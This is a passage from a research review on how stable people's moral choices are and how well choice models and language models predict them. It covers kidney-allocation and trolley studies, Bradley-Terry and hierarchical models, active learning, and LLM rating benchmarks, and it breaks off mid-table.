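Consistency seems to depend on how close the decision is for the person making it. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a choice model to each participant's answers and used the weights to give every patient a priority score. On the hard cases, answers were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this association may come from the fitting method, because the answers used to fit the weights included the repeated cases. If a participant switched between two patients, that would have brought the patients' fitted scores closer together.

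This makes a person's moral weights harder to learn. Almost any set of weights gives the same answer to an easy choice, so easy choices provide little information about how the person trades years of life against waiting time. Close choices provide much more, but people answer them less consistently.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes across all sixty choices in a session. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. This small difference makes people look less consistent than they are, because the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person drew on only one session each. When the researchers simulated participants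 who followed a fixed rule without deviating, the models of single sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Much of the disagreement between a person's sessions therefore comes from fitting a model to only sixty answers, and the nine-point gap between 79.6% and 88.6% is a better guide to the person's own inconsistency.

### A larger study, and the cost to prediction

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study by some of the same researchers, analysed responses from 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session again had sixty choices between kidney patients described by eight features, and six choices appeared twice in every session. In one of the hardest, patient A had waited longer, could work more hours and had no criminal record, while patient B had four children to A's two, was expected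 to gain more years of life and was less likely to reject the kidney.

Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the case, and more often when more considerations conflicted. The researchers avoided the circularity in the earlier study by estimating how difficult each case was for each person from that person's answers to the non-repeated choices. Participants still changed their answers more often on cases that were harder for them. About two-thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks dropped out before completing three sessions, so the results describe those who stayed, who may be more consistent than those who left.

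Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session to test whether people's apparent reasons were shifting. A person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Participants who gave stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on and to put more weight on the one that mattered most to them. Participants with the least stable answers and models kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. The measure of this shift adds up the changes from session to session, so it was bound to rise for everyone, but it reached high levels in this group.

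To test how instability affects prediction, the researchers divided participants at the median on both measures and compared the 147 people who were stable on both with the 153 who were unstable on both. For each person, they trained a small neural network on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, but this model made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

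The noise ceiling implies an association of this kind, but the size of the gap should be interpreted with care because one of the two measures used to form the groups was how well each person's session models agreed. People whose choices are hard to model are likely to have session models that disagree and also to be hard to predict, even if they follow a perfectly consistent but complicated rule.

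Predictions also got worse as the training data got older. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, errors in the unstable group increased with time for three of the four training sessions. Errors in the stable group also rose slowly, again for three of the four. A model that predicts someone's moral choices well now may therefore soon need new answers from that person.

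### Sacrificial dilemmas

Kidney allocation is unfamiliar to most people, which might make their answers unusually changeable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, studied the kind of case that moral psychologists use most. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which someone could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", then rated it again about a week later with the characters' names changed.

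About half of the ratings changed. On average, 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, meaning that the participant switched between thinking the agent should act and thinking the agent should not. This figure ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. The average reversal was 3.56 points, which is not a small change. About 11% more of the ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Even so, 46% of participants did not reverse their judgment on any of the six dilemmas.

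The 14% is the share of people whose two answers conflict, so it isn't directly comparable to the 14% instability in the kidney study, which is the share of answers that depart from a person's usual choice. A person with a stability of 0.86 gives conflicting answers on two occasions about 24% of the time. If everyone is equally consistent, a conflict rate of 14% corresponds to a stability of about 0.92. Judgments of sacrificial dilemmas therefore seem somewhat steadier than choices between closely matched patients.

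The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. Under the usual assumption of independent errors, the best possible predictor would correlate with a single set of ratings at about 0.81, the square root of 0.66. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) applies the same rule to the average ratings of different societies and gets a ceiling of 0.90. The 0.81 ceiling applies to predicting how people differ in their ratings of the same dilemma, which the crowd baseline cannot do.

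*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that judgments about dilemmas that pit lives against one another were about as stable as responses to items from two questionnaires about general moral beliefs, so these dilemmas do not seem to be a special case.

### Noise, a change of mind, or no settled view?

Someone who answers differently the second time may have a settled view that they failed to express on one occasion, may have changed their mind, or may never have had a settled view. The researchers disagree more about which explanation applies than about how often answers change. People building a system to predict moral judgments need to know which applies, because the system should predict something different in each case.

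If the changes are noise, the target is the person's usual answer, and researchers should repeat their questions and take the majority response. The best evidence for this reading comes from a third round of *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, in which 241 participants judged the dilemmas again. Those who had reversed a judgment in the second round were more likely than others to reverse one again. This fits noise better than reasoned changes of view, which people should have kept. Participants who said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind accounted for only about 19% of the reversals, though self-reports are weak evidence because people often misjudge why they answered as they did. The noise may also come partly from the survey itself. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong allow that people might judge more consistently in real life, where they would take the decision more seriously.

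If people have changed their minds, the target is their latest view, not an average of it and their older answers, and the noise ceiling has to be recalculated. If a participant picks patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five, stability is only 50%, but a program that always predicts a repeat of the previous answer is right eight times out of nine. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats the consistency of people's survey answers as a lower bound because some of the changes are real changes of opinion.

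Even when a change lasts, though, later choices aren't always a better guide than earlier ones. The participants who relied on fewer features over time may have been discovering what they really cared about, which would make their later choices the better guide. But if they were getting tired and looking only at the feature that mattered most to them, the earlier choices would be better. Keswani and colleagues point out that the record of choices looks the same in both cases.

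If someone has no settled view, a system should predict a probability near 50% or say that the person is undecided. A system that always answers "patient A" for such a person would be as accurate as any other, but it would report a preference that the person doesn't have. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who finds two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each day and still follow a consistent policy. A tool that advises on real kidney allocation would need to report the tie, because the choice matters to the patients.

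Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is not just random noise, because it increases with the difficulty of the case, but noise would produce the same pattern. A small random disturbance that affects every decision equally will reverse choices between patients with nearly equal claims much more often than choices between patients whose claims differ widely. The link with difficulty is therefore consistent both with people having a settled view that they apply with some noise and with their having no view about close cases.

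Better-designed surveys could separate some of these explanations. Someone who answers the same question differently within one session has had little time to change their mind, since sessions in the larger kidney study lasted about 22 minutes. If an answer changes and then stays the same over many sessions, the change is unlikely to be noise. An "I can't decide" option would let people without a view say so. But to distinguish fatigue from reflection, researchers need to ask people how they decided, as some have done in interviews about the same kidney choices.

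## How well do models fitted to people's choices predict their next choices?

A simple choice model fitted to about 270 of one person's answers predicts roughly nine in ten of that person's other choices between kidney patients, and more elaborate models do little better. Many of the pairs have an answer that almost everyone would give, so it is hard to tell how much of this accuracy comes from information about the person.

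### From features to a probability

A choice model calculates each option's utility, the weighted sum of its features, and predicts the choice only from the difference between the two utilities.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical pair of patients from the kidney research. Patient A can work fewer hours than patient B but has three elderly dependents and has waited longer. The table applies invented weights to this pair.

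| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Invented weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 | −20 | 0.02 | −0.4 |
| Years of life gained | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Elderly dependents | 3 | 0 | +3 | 0.40 | +1.2 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 1 | +4 | 0.10 | +0.4 |
| **Utility difference** | | | | | **+1.2** |

The logistic rule turns the difference into a probability:

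$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.2}} \approx 0.77$$

If this participant cared four times as much about work hours, that row would contribute −1.6, the total would be zero, and the prediction would be 50%.

The logistic rule is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Their model gives every option a positive strength $s$, and an option's chance of being chosen is its share of the two strengths:

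$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

Setting each strength to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is the option's utility, gives the logistic rule. In the example, A's strength is $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ times B's. This ratio describes how much more often the participant would pick A than B, but it does not show that A's claim to the kidney is 3.3 times as strong. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* makes this objection to a kidney study in which 289 online workers compared eight types of patient. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean society should value the young patient nine times as much, because even a slight advantage would produce a huge ratio if everyone noticed it and acted on it.

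To fit the weights, a program starts with a guess and corrects it after each answer:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y-p)(x_A-x_B)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the participant picked A and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the predicted probability of A, and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the participant in the example picks B, $y-p$ is −0.77, so the weights on dependents and waiting time fall and the weight on work hours rises. The weight on years of life does not change, because both patients would gain 25 years. The program goes through the answers repeatedly until the log loss stops falling. Most programs also penalise large weights to limit the influence of a few odd answers.

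### Two early models of Moral Machine choices

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* uses comparisons from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, with 14 comparisons per person. Because that is fewer than the model's 22 weights, many different sets of weights fit a visitor's answers equally well.

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues designed that system to make one decision for the whole group. They fitted a model to each visitor's choices, combined the models into one summary of everyone's preferences, and used the summary to decide each new dilemma. They used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. In this model, an option's utility varies from one occasion to the next following a normal distribution, and the voter picks the option with the higher utility on that occasion.

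Different voting rules can elect different winners from the same ballots, but the team proved that, under the summary model, the choice doesn't matter among rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalise an option for moving up someone's ranking. Every such rule accepts the option with the highest average utility, so the car can calculate that option directly.

The proof depends on the summary model describing the voters fairly well. In a real electorate, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case the choice of voting rule may decide the outcome. The summary model cannot represent such a cycle, because it places all the options on a single scale of average utility.

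The team tested the learning and summarising steps on simulated voters before using the Moral Machine data. Success at this task would be little evidence that the model predicts individuals' choices well. If the model overestimates how much one visitor cares about children and underestimates it for another, the two errors can cancel in the summary, so the collective decision can be good even if the model predicts most visitors' choices poorly.

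Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, did try to predict individuals. They first reduced the description of each outcome from 24 numbers to 18 more general features. A female doctor, for example, counts both as female and as a doctor, so a choice about her also provides information about other women and other doctors. They then assumed that each person's weights vary around the average weights of a group:

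$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w_g, \Sigma_g)$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of weights for person $i$, $w_g$ is the group's average, and $\Sigma_g$ describes how much people's weights differ and which weights tend to go together. A model like this, called hierarchical, estimates the group's and each person's weights at the same time. It uses the group estimates to help fill in weights that a person's own answers leave uncertain.

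An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the group's average weight on sparing doctors is 1.0, with a variance of 0.25 between people. One visitor's eight answers suggest a weight of 3.0, but so few answers are unreliable, and that estimate has a variance of 1.0. The model weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

$$\frac{1.0/0.25 + 3.0/1.0}{1/0.25 + 1/1.0} = 1.4$$

The estimate stays near the group's average. If ten times as many answers pointed to 3.0, the estimate would rise to about 2.4. The model also learns from related features. If people who favour babies usually favour pregnant women too, a visitor's choices about babies will shift the estimate for pregnant women.

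Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on the first 13 choices of ten thousand visitors. They trained on eight choices per visitor and predicted the other five, using groups of 4 to 128 visitors. They compared the hierarchical model with two models that gave everyone the same weights, and with one that fitted each visitor separately. Larger groups improved the hierarchical model and both shared-weight models, but not the separate models, because each used only that visitor's choices.

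Hardly any two visitors saw the same dilemma, so there is no average answer to use as a baseline. The nearest equivalent is a model that uses the same weights for everyone. Kim and colleagues report a gain over such models, which they attribute to the individual weights. They plot the accuracies but give no figure for the gain. The shared-weight models were also trained on 128 people at most, and one trained on many thousands might have predicted better. Still, the result suggests that eight answers from a person can be enough to improve on shared weights, provided the model can also learn from other people's answers.

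### Learning a rule for each feature

In interviews about kidney allocation, some participants said they only cared whether a patient had any dependents at all. A model with one weight per feature can't represent this rule, because it assumes that a third dependent counts as much as the first. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that can represent such rules.

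Their model works in two stages. It first converts each feature into points, using a curve that it learns from the person's choices. It then adds up the points and compares the two patients by a fixed rule:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i \left[h_i(x_{A,i}) - h_i(x_{B,i})\right]\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the learned curve for feature $i$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If every curve is a straight line, this is the ordinary logistic model. For someone who cares only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, the curve for dependents jumps at one dependent and is flat after that. A curve can also depend on another feature, so that years of life, for example, can count for more when a patient has no dependents.

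Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from axioms, or basic conditions on how someone chooses. The first three are:

1. Swapping the patients' positions on the screen must not affect who gets the kidney.
2. The probability of choosing A over C must follow from the probabilities for A over B and B over C. Under the logistic rule, for example, two probabilities of 73% imply 88% for A over C.
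3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there must be a rival over whom the person would choose that patient with exactly that probability.

They prove that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if each patient had a single score. A fourth condition requires that the effect of changing two features together follow from the effects of changing each one alone, so the score splits into one contribution per feature. A looser version allows certain features to alter how the others count.

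The conditions are idealisations. The third cannot literally hold in the first of the two kidney studies that Cousins and colleagues use, because its four features have three levels each, which allows only 81 different patients. The second rules out a method that some interviewed participants described, which is to count how many features favour each patient. Suppose three patients have the following dependents, decades of life gained and years waiting:

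| Patient | Dependents | Decades gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Patient Q beats patient P on two of three features, R beats Q on two, and P beats R on two. A model that scores each patient separately cannot reproduce this cycle. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real choices sometimes violate their axioms, which they present as a description of how people would ideally like to decide.

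They tested the model on 15 participants from Study One and 40 from Study Two of the two-week kidney research by Boerstler and colleagues. Removing repeated cases left about 383 answers per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two. They trained a separate model for each person on a random 70% of the answers, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this twenty times. They also created five simulated decision-makers who followed rules like those people had described in interviews. The table shows the average accuracy on held-out answers.

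| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (one weight per feature) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 89% | 88% | – |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Sum of smooth curves, one per feature | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Nearest neighbours (copies answers to similar pairs) | 85% | 82% | 79% |
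| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Bradley–Terry with neural-network scores | 90% | 78% | 77% |

For real participants, the two-stage model was hardly more accurate than logistic regression. The one-point difference in Study Two is small compared with the standard deviation of about five points in each model's accuracy. The two-stage model's advantage was four points for simulated decision-makers, but most of them used thresholds or similar rules that it can represent and a linear model cannot. It had no advantage for the one exception, a decision-maker who counted the features in each patient's favour. The cycle among P, Q and R would lead one to expect this.

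The Bradley–Terry model that scored 78% in Study Two used a neural network to calculate each patient's score, and about 230 training answers may have been too few for the network. This poor result does not count against the Bradley–Terry rule itself, because logistic regression on feature differences follows the same rule.

Researchers can test whether response times help predict choices by using a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up over time until it reaches a threshold for one option. Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues note that logistic models leave out response times and changes of mind. In Moral Machine data, Kim and colleagues found that American visitors took longer over dilemmas where the fitted probability was close to 50%, so response times carry information about how close a decision was. But in the kidney studies, the drift-diffusion model was a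 point less accurate than logistic regression.

The two-stage model may be more useful for describing how someone chooses. For P4, a participant who was hard to predict, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree. Its curves suggested that P4 mostly looked at dependents and drinking, ignored past crimes, treated one dependent much like two, and considered years of life only when a patient had no dependents. Logistic regression identified the two important features and the one that P4 ignored, but it could not represent the other patterns. Such curves could predict choices well without describing how people actually think.

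### How much of the 90% is about the person?

Some pairs in Study One are easy to predict. Assuming everyone agrees that dependents and years of life count in a patient's favour and that drinking and crimes count against, one patient is at least as good as the other on every feature in 37.5% of randomly drawn pairs. A program that picked the better patient in those pairs and guessed at random in the rest would be right about 69% of the time without using any participants' answers. If the two-stage model gets all the easy pairs right, its overall score of 90% implies about 84% on the harder ones. That may be close to the noise ceiling, since participants in the same research gave their usual answer to contested cases 86% to 90% of the time.

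Cousins and colleagues trained every model in their comparison on one person's answers alone, so they had no crowd baseline. The natural one would be a logistic model fitted to all the other participants. In Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two, models of two different people agreed 73.4% of the time, which is a rough guide to how well such a baseline would do. The gap between 73.4% and 90% suggests that personal weights help. But a model of the whole group would probably predict a participant better than a model of one random stranger, so the gain over the crowd is likely to be smaller than this gap.

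### Getting by with fewer answers

Few people will answer 270 questions about kidneys to train a model of their views. One solution is a model with fewer weights, which can be fitted to fewer answers. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) takes this approach to everyday moral dilemmas written in ordinary language. A language model can turn each action into a list of 4,096 numbers that reflect its meaning, but twenty choices are too few to determine a weight for each number. The researchers had a language model write reasons for choosing either action in many pairs, then group these reasons into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, privacy and respect for tradition. They located each dimension within the 4,096 numbers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with ten weights to each person's choices.

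The model predicted each of a person's 20 choices after training on the other 19. Among 153 people, it was 8.1 percentage points more accurate than a model that used ten random directions. Other participants saw the program's guesses about their values, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", after each choice. Letting them confirm or remove the guesses added another 4.5 points, and letting them adjust the guesses on a five-level scale added 2.3.

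Ten random directions are a weak baseline, however. A model with the same ten dimensions but one set of weights for everyone would have shown whether the personal weights mattered, but Wojtowicz and colleagues do not report one. Their question, which action was "more ethical or understandable", is also broader than a moral judgment, because people can understand an act they think is wrong.

Participants' approval was a poor guide to accuracy. In a parallel experiment on choosing films, people preferred summaries of their tastes that took account of the guesses they had confirmed or removed. Predictions that used those corrections were 0.7 points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who agree with a list of their moral values may be similarly mistaken about what it can predict.

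### Choosing the questions

A program can also ask fewer questions by choosing them carefully, which is called active learning. Suppose that 1,000 sets of weights are still plausible for someone, and half of them favour each patient in a certain pair. The person's answer eliminates 500 sets, whereas asking about a pair on which all 1,000 agree would eliminate none. Ten questions that each halve the remaining sets, all answered reliably, would leave about one.

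The drawback of this efficiency is that a single uncharacteristic answer can eliminate the correct weights. Bayesian methods reduce this risk by making weights that conflict with an answer less probable instead of discarding them. Keswani and colleagues used simulated participants to compare two active methods with asking about random pairs. One method was Bayesian and asked about the pair on which the plausible models disagreed most. The other asked about the pair that its current best model scored most nearly equal. They examined how both methods performed when the participants broke the usual assumptions.

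Some simulated participants changed their preferences after the first few answers by switching to a simpler rule, considering more features, or adopting entirely different values. When there were few features, the Bayesian method recovered and soon did better than random questions. When there were many features and the change was drastic, both active methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because they had relied on answers that no longer reflected the participant's views.

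Others followed a rule that the program could not represent. If a participant uses a short decision tree and the program fits one weight per feature, even well-chosen questions can only help it find the weights that best approximate the tree. Active learning had no advantage when the mismatch was large. This may be less of a problem for kidney choices, where a model with one weight per feature predicted real people about as well as the two-stage model did.

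Only some kinds of noise removed the Bayesian method's advantage. It still needed fewer questions when participants had fixed weights and made mistakes mainly on close calls. When the weights varied from one answer to the next, it was more efficient only if the variation was small. Real participants do waver mostly on close calls, as in the first case, but some also seem to change how much weight they give each feature from session to session.

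These results come entirely from simulated participants. Unlike random questioning, active learning selects questions to suit one type of model, so the answers may be poor training data for researchers who later want to fit another type.

### What a forced choice leaves out

So far, the aim has been to predict which of two options someone will pick. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) argues that even a complete record of such choices can misrepresent what a person wants from an automated system. Its central idea is internal pluralism, which means that a person may hold several moral priorities at once, with no settled way of weighing them against each other.

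Some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a participant wants kidneys to be shared equally between the north and the south of a country. If two patients differ only in where they live, she has no reason to prefer either one, so she picks the northern patient about half the time. A second participant, who doesn't care where patients live, does the same. A choice model would give both participants a weight of zero on region. A system that broke every tie in favour of the north would match both models, but only the second participant would find it acceptable. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest priorities of this kind cannot be detected from pairwise comparisons, even by a researcher who knows that they might exist. Weaker ones can affect the comparisons in ways that a standard model represents incorrectly.

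Other priorities do apply to a single case but conflict with one another. Flanigan and Si compare a trolley that will kill either a thousand people or the participant's mother with a choice between running over an old sandwich and running over a plastic bag. Someone may be unable to decide in the first case because strong priorities conflict, and in the second because neither option matters much to them. The logistic model does not distinguish these situations, because it keeps only the net total. The imaginary participant who cared four times as much about work hours had 1.6 points in favour of each patient, which gave a prediction of 50%. Someone with no view about either patient would get the same prediction. Flanigan and Si show that Bradley–Terry and similar models are a special case of their framework, one where every priority applies to single cases and conflict makes no difference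 to behaviour.

They also simulated people who had to answer despite such conflicts and did so by following their most important priority, habitually favouring one side, or choosing at random. A program that assumed these people were choosing in the ordinary way learned their priorities much less accurately on some measures and slightly less on others. Letting the simulated people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed. This makes sense, because a report of indecision reveals that neither side clearly came out ahead, which a forced choice can't show.

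Earlier work solves part of this problem. In 1967 and 1970, statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties, and in 2021 McElfresh and colleagues proposed several models of indecision. In those models, indecision depends on the overall utilities of the two options, whereas Flanigan and Si explain it by the separate priorities that favour each option. Neither approach helps with the participant who wants an equal share for each region, because her wish is about all the decisions taken together.

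Choice models can predict well even if this argument is right. If a participant always saves family members, a model with a feature for family can predict that perfectly, however painful the choice was. Hidden conflict lowers accuracy only when it makes the answers erratic. The conflict matters much more when someone plans to hand decisions over to the fitted model, because the model's weights will then determine the outcome in cases the participant never resolved. Flanigan and Si would keep pairwise comparisons, but suggest also asking people directly what their priorities are and using the answers to interpret their choices.

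### Beyond the crowd and beyond one domain

Of the tests on real people described here, only the one by Kim and colleagues compared personal weights with weights shared by everyone, so it alone offers direct evidence that personal weights beat something like the crowd baseline. It used eight answers per person. The test with the highest accuracy used about 230 to 270 training answers per person and did not make that comparison.

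None of these studies tested whether a person's weights carry over to another moral domain. Kim and colleagues trained and tested their models on choices about self-driving cars, and Cousins and colleagues used choices about kidney allocation for both. Wojtowicz and colleagues say they did not study transfer between domains.

Such a test would be hard to set up for most choice models, because many of their features apply to only one kind of dilemma. Years spent waiting for a kidney and a patient's drinking, for example, have no place in a model of choices about cars with failed brakes. A few features, such as age, could appear in both kinds of dilemma, but someone who would save a child from a car might still give a kidney to whoever has waited longest. General dimensions like moral integrity or efficiency are more promising, because a language model can score almost any written option on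 them. A researcher could fit a person's weights on twenty everyday dilemmas, use them to predict the same person's kidney choices, and check whether those weights predict better than the average participant's.

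## How closely do language models match average moral judgments, including on new cases?

Researchers can ask a language model about almost any scenario psychologists have written, because it needs only the text. Its ratings of well-known cases closely match people's average ratings. Researchers disagree about how well this match holds for new cases.

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from published psychology studies and reported a widely cited correlation of 0.95 with the ratings people had given. According to Schröder and colleagues, the match held across participants' ages and genders, and it encouraged the idea that a model could replace participants, at least in studies built from short scenarios. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and is long out of date, but researchers argue over the same scenarios in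 later studies.

### High correlations, wrong ratings

Matthew Grizzard's comparison of 940 people with two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (a GPT-3.5 model from 2022) and GPT-4o (from 2024), seems at first to contradict this result. Although the correlations were high, Ohio State University reports clear gaps between ChatGPT's ratings and people's on 52 of the 60 situations.

Both findings can be true because the models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Spreading ratings out in this way hardly affects their correlation with people's ratings.

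A high correlation is also easy to get on scenarios like these. Schröder and colleagues list the average human ratings, on a scale from −4 to +4, for thirty scenarios from the 2023 set. Sixteen of the averages lie between +2.40 and +3.40, and the other fourteen lie between −3.49 and −1.96. A program that answered +1 to every good act and −1 to every bad one would have a correlation of 0.99 with these averages. The four language models they tested had correlations between 0.97 and 0.99.

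A near-perfect score on these thirty scenarios therefore shows that a model can distinguish good acts, such as looking for a briefcase's owner, from very bad ones, such as breaking a wounded soldier's hand. It provides almost no evidence of whether the model can judge how much worse one bad act is than another. The full set of 464 scenarios includes milder acts, so the original 0.95 may have been harder to reach.

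*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, which shares three authors with the 2023 study, provides a yardstick for judging the gap between a model's ratings and the human average. The researchers randomly split their human raters into two halves and compared the halves' average ratings of each scenario. These differed by 0.23 points on average. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times, and the difference was significantly greater than zero every time. Since two halves of the same group of people also differ significantly, a statistically significant gap between a model and the human average is only a weak criticism by itself.

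A better criticism is that the models' errors are large. If two halves of the sample differ by 0.23 points, the full sample's averages are probably off by about 0.14, which would add only about 0.02 to a model's mean squared error. The most accurate of the four models in that study had a mean squared error of 0.57, and GPT-5's was 1.00. GPT-5 was therefore typically wrong by about one point on a nine-point scale, and very little of that error came from noise in the human ratings.

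### Small edits that change the meaning

Schröder and colleagues edited thirty of the 2023 scenarios so that each looked nearly the same but meant something different, sometimes by changing a single letter. In one, a person who had cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". The edits tested whether models had done well on the 2023 scenarios only because their training data contained similar sentences. The researchers analysed answers from 374 Americans, each of whom had rated either the original or the reworded set. The models received the same instructions as the participants, including a warning that some behaviours might seem bizarre, plus a few example scenarios with ratings. The researchers ran every query ten times.

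| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur (2025) | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Between the two versions of a scenario, people's ratings changed about five times as much as GPT-4o-mini's and nearly twice as much as Centaur's. Participants gave campaigning for the release of prisoners an average of +2.60 when the prisoners were wrongfully convicted and −1.35 when they were rightfully convicted, while GPT-4o-mini gave +3.86 and +3.81. Participants approved of someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves (+2.56), but not of someone who pays them off before buying food for their children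 (−0.32). GPT-4o-mini's rating rose slightly, from +3.70 to +3.81. Across all thirty scenarios, the human average changed sign eight times, once only barely, and GPT-4o-mini's never did.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios had a correlation of 0.98 with people's ratings of the original scenarios, but only 0.53 with people's ratings of the reworded ones. Using people's ratings of the original scenarios to predict their ratings of the reworded ones would have given a correlation of 0.54. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini did no better than this. Llama and Centaur did a little better, but with thirty scenarios the difference between 0.54 and 0.64 could easily be due to chance.

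Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on psychology experiments, and the two models' results were almost the same. Both responded to the edits more than the two OpenAI models did, and their ratings of the original and reworded versions weren't significantly more strongly correlated than people's. A second test, however, found that they differed from people. A single line relating original ratings to reworded ratings should fit both people and a model that reacts to rewording as they do, but separate lines fitted significantly better for Llama and for Centaur.

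The narrower range of human ratings explains only a small part of the drop in correlations. The average ratings of the reworded scenarios have a standard deviation of about 1.3 instead of 2.9, and a narrower range lowers any correlation. If a model's errors had stayed the same size, this alone would have lowered a correlation of 0.97 to about 0.87, and one of 0.99 to about 0.95. The actual correlations were between 0.46 and 0.64.

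Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise based on similar wording rather than similar meaning. A model with this fault would fail in situations nobody has tested, which are the ones researchers run experiments to learn about.

### The reply: confusing sentences

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* replies that some of the edited sentences barely make sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." If people can't tell what happened, their average rating is not a judgment a model ought to reproduce.

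Some of the human ratings look strange. Participants gave +1.76 to someone who helped a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", which suggests that many of them read "into" as "across". GPT-4o-mini, which gave +3.60, may have made much the same mistake.

To create new cases that people would understand, the researchers rewrote 72 scenarios from the 2023 set, changing how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the person affected was, or whether the agent meant to do it. A sample of 727 people, chosen to match the United States population in ethnicity, gender and age, rated the scenarios from −4 to +4, and four models rated them too.

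| Model | Original: correlation | Original: squared error | Rewritten: correlation | Rewritten: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 0.97 | 1.56 | 0.89 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| Qwen-3-32B (2025) | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

All four models did slightly worse on the rewritten scenarios. Averaged over the models, the typical error grew by 0.08 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.20. The increase was not statistically significant, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out a large loss of accuracy on these scenarios.

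It is less clear how demanding the reply's test was, because the reply doesn't report how closely people's ratings of its original and rewritten scenarios correlated. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, that correlation was 0.54, so a model had to respond to the edits to do well. If the reply's rewriting changed people's ratings only a little, a model that didn't respond to the changes could still have scored above 0.9.

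GPT-5's squared error was almost twice as large as Qwen-3-32B's, although neither model's ratings were too harsh or too lenient overall. The larger error therefore likely came from the spread of GPT-5's ratings, which were probably too extreme, as in Grizzard's study.

### How much of the gap does confusion explain?

The researchers also asked people to rate how confusing each sentence in the thirty disputed pairs was. The reworded sentences averaged 2.70 for confusion, while the other three sets of scenarios averaged between 1.44 and 1.58. People also disagreed more about the reworded sentences, whose moral ratings had an average standard deviation of 1.66, compared with 1.30 for the originals. The models' errors tended to be larger on sentences that people found more confusing or disagreed about more.

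They then used regression to estimate how much worse the models would have done on the reworded sentences if these had been no more confusing or divisive than the originals.

| What the regression holds constant | Extra error on reworded sentences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
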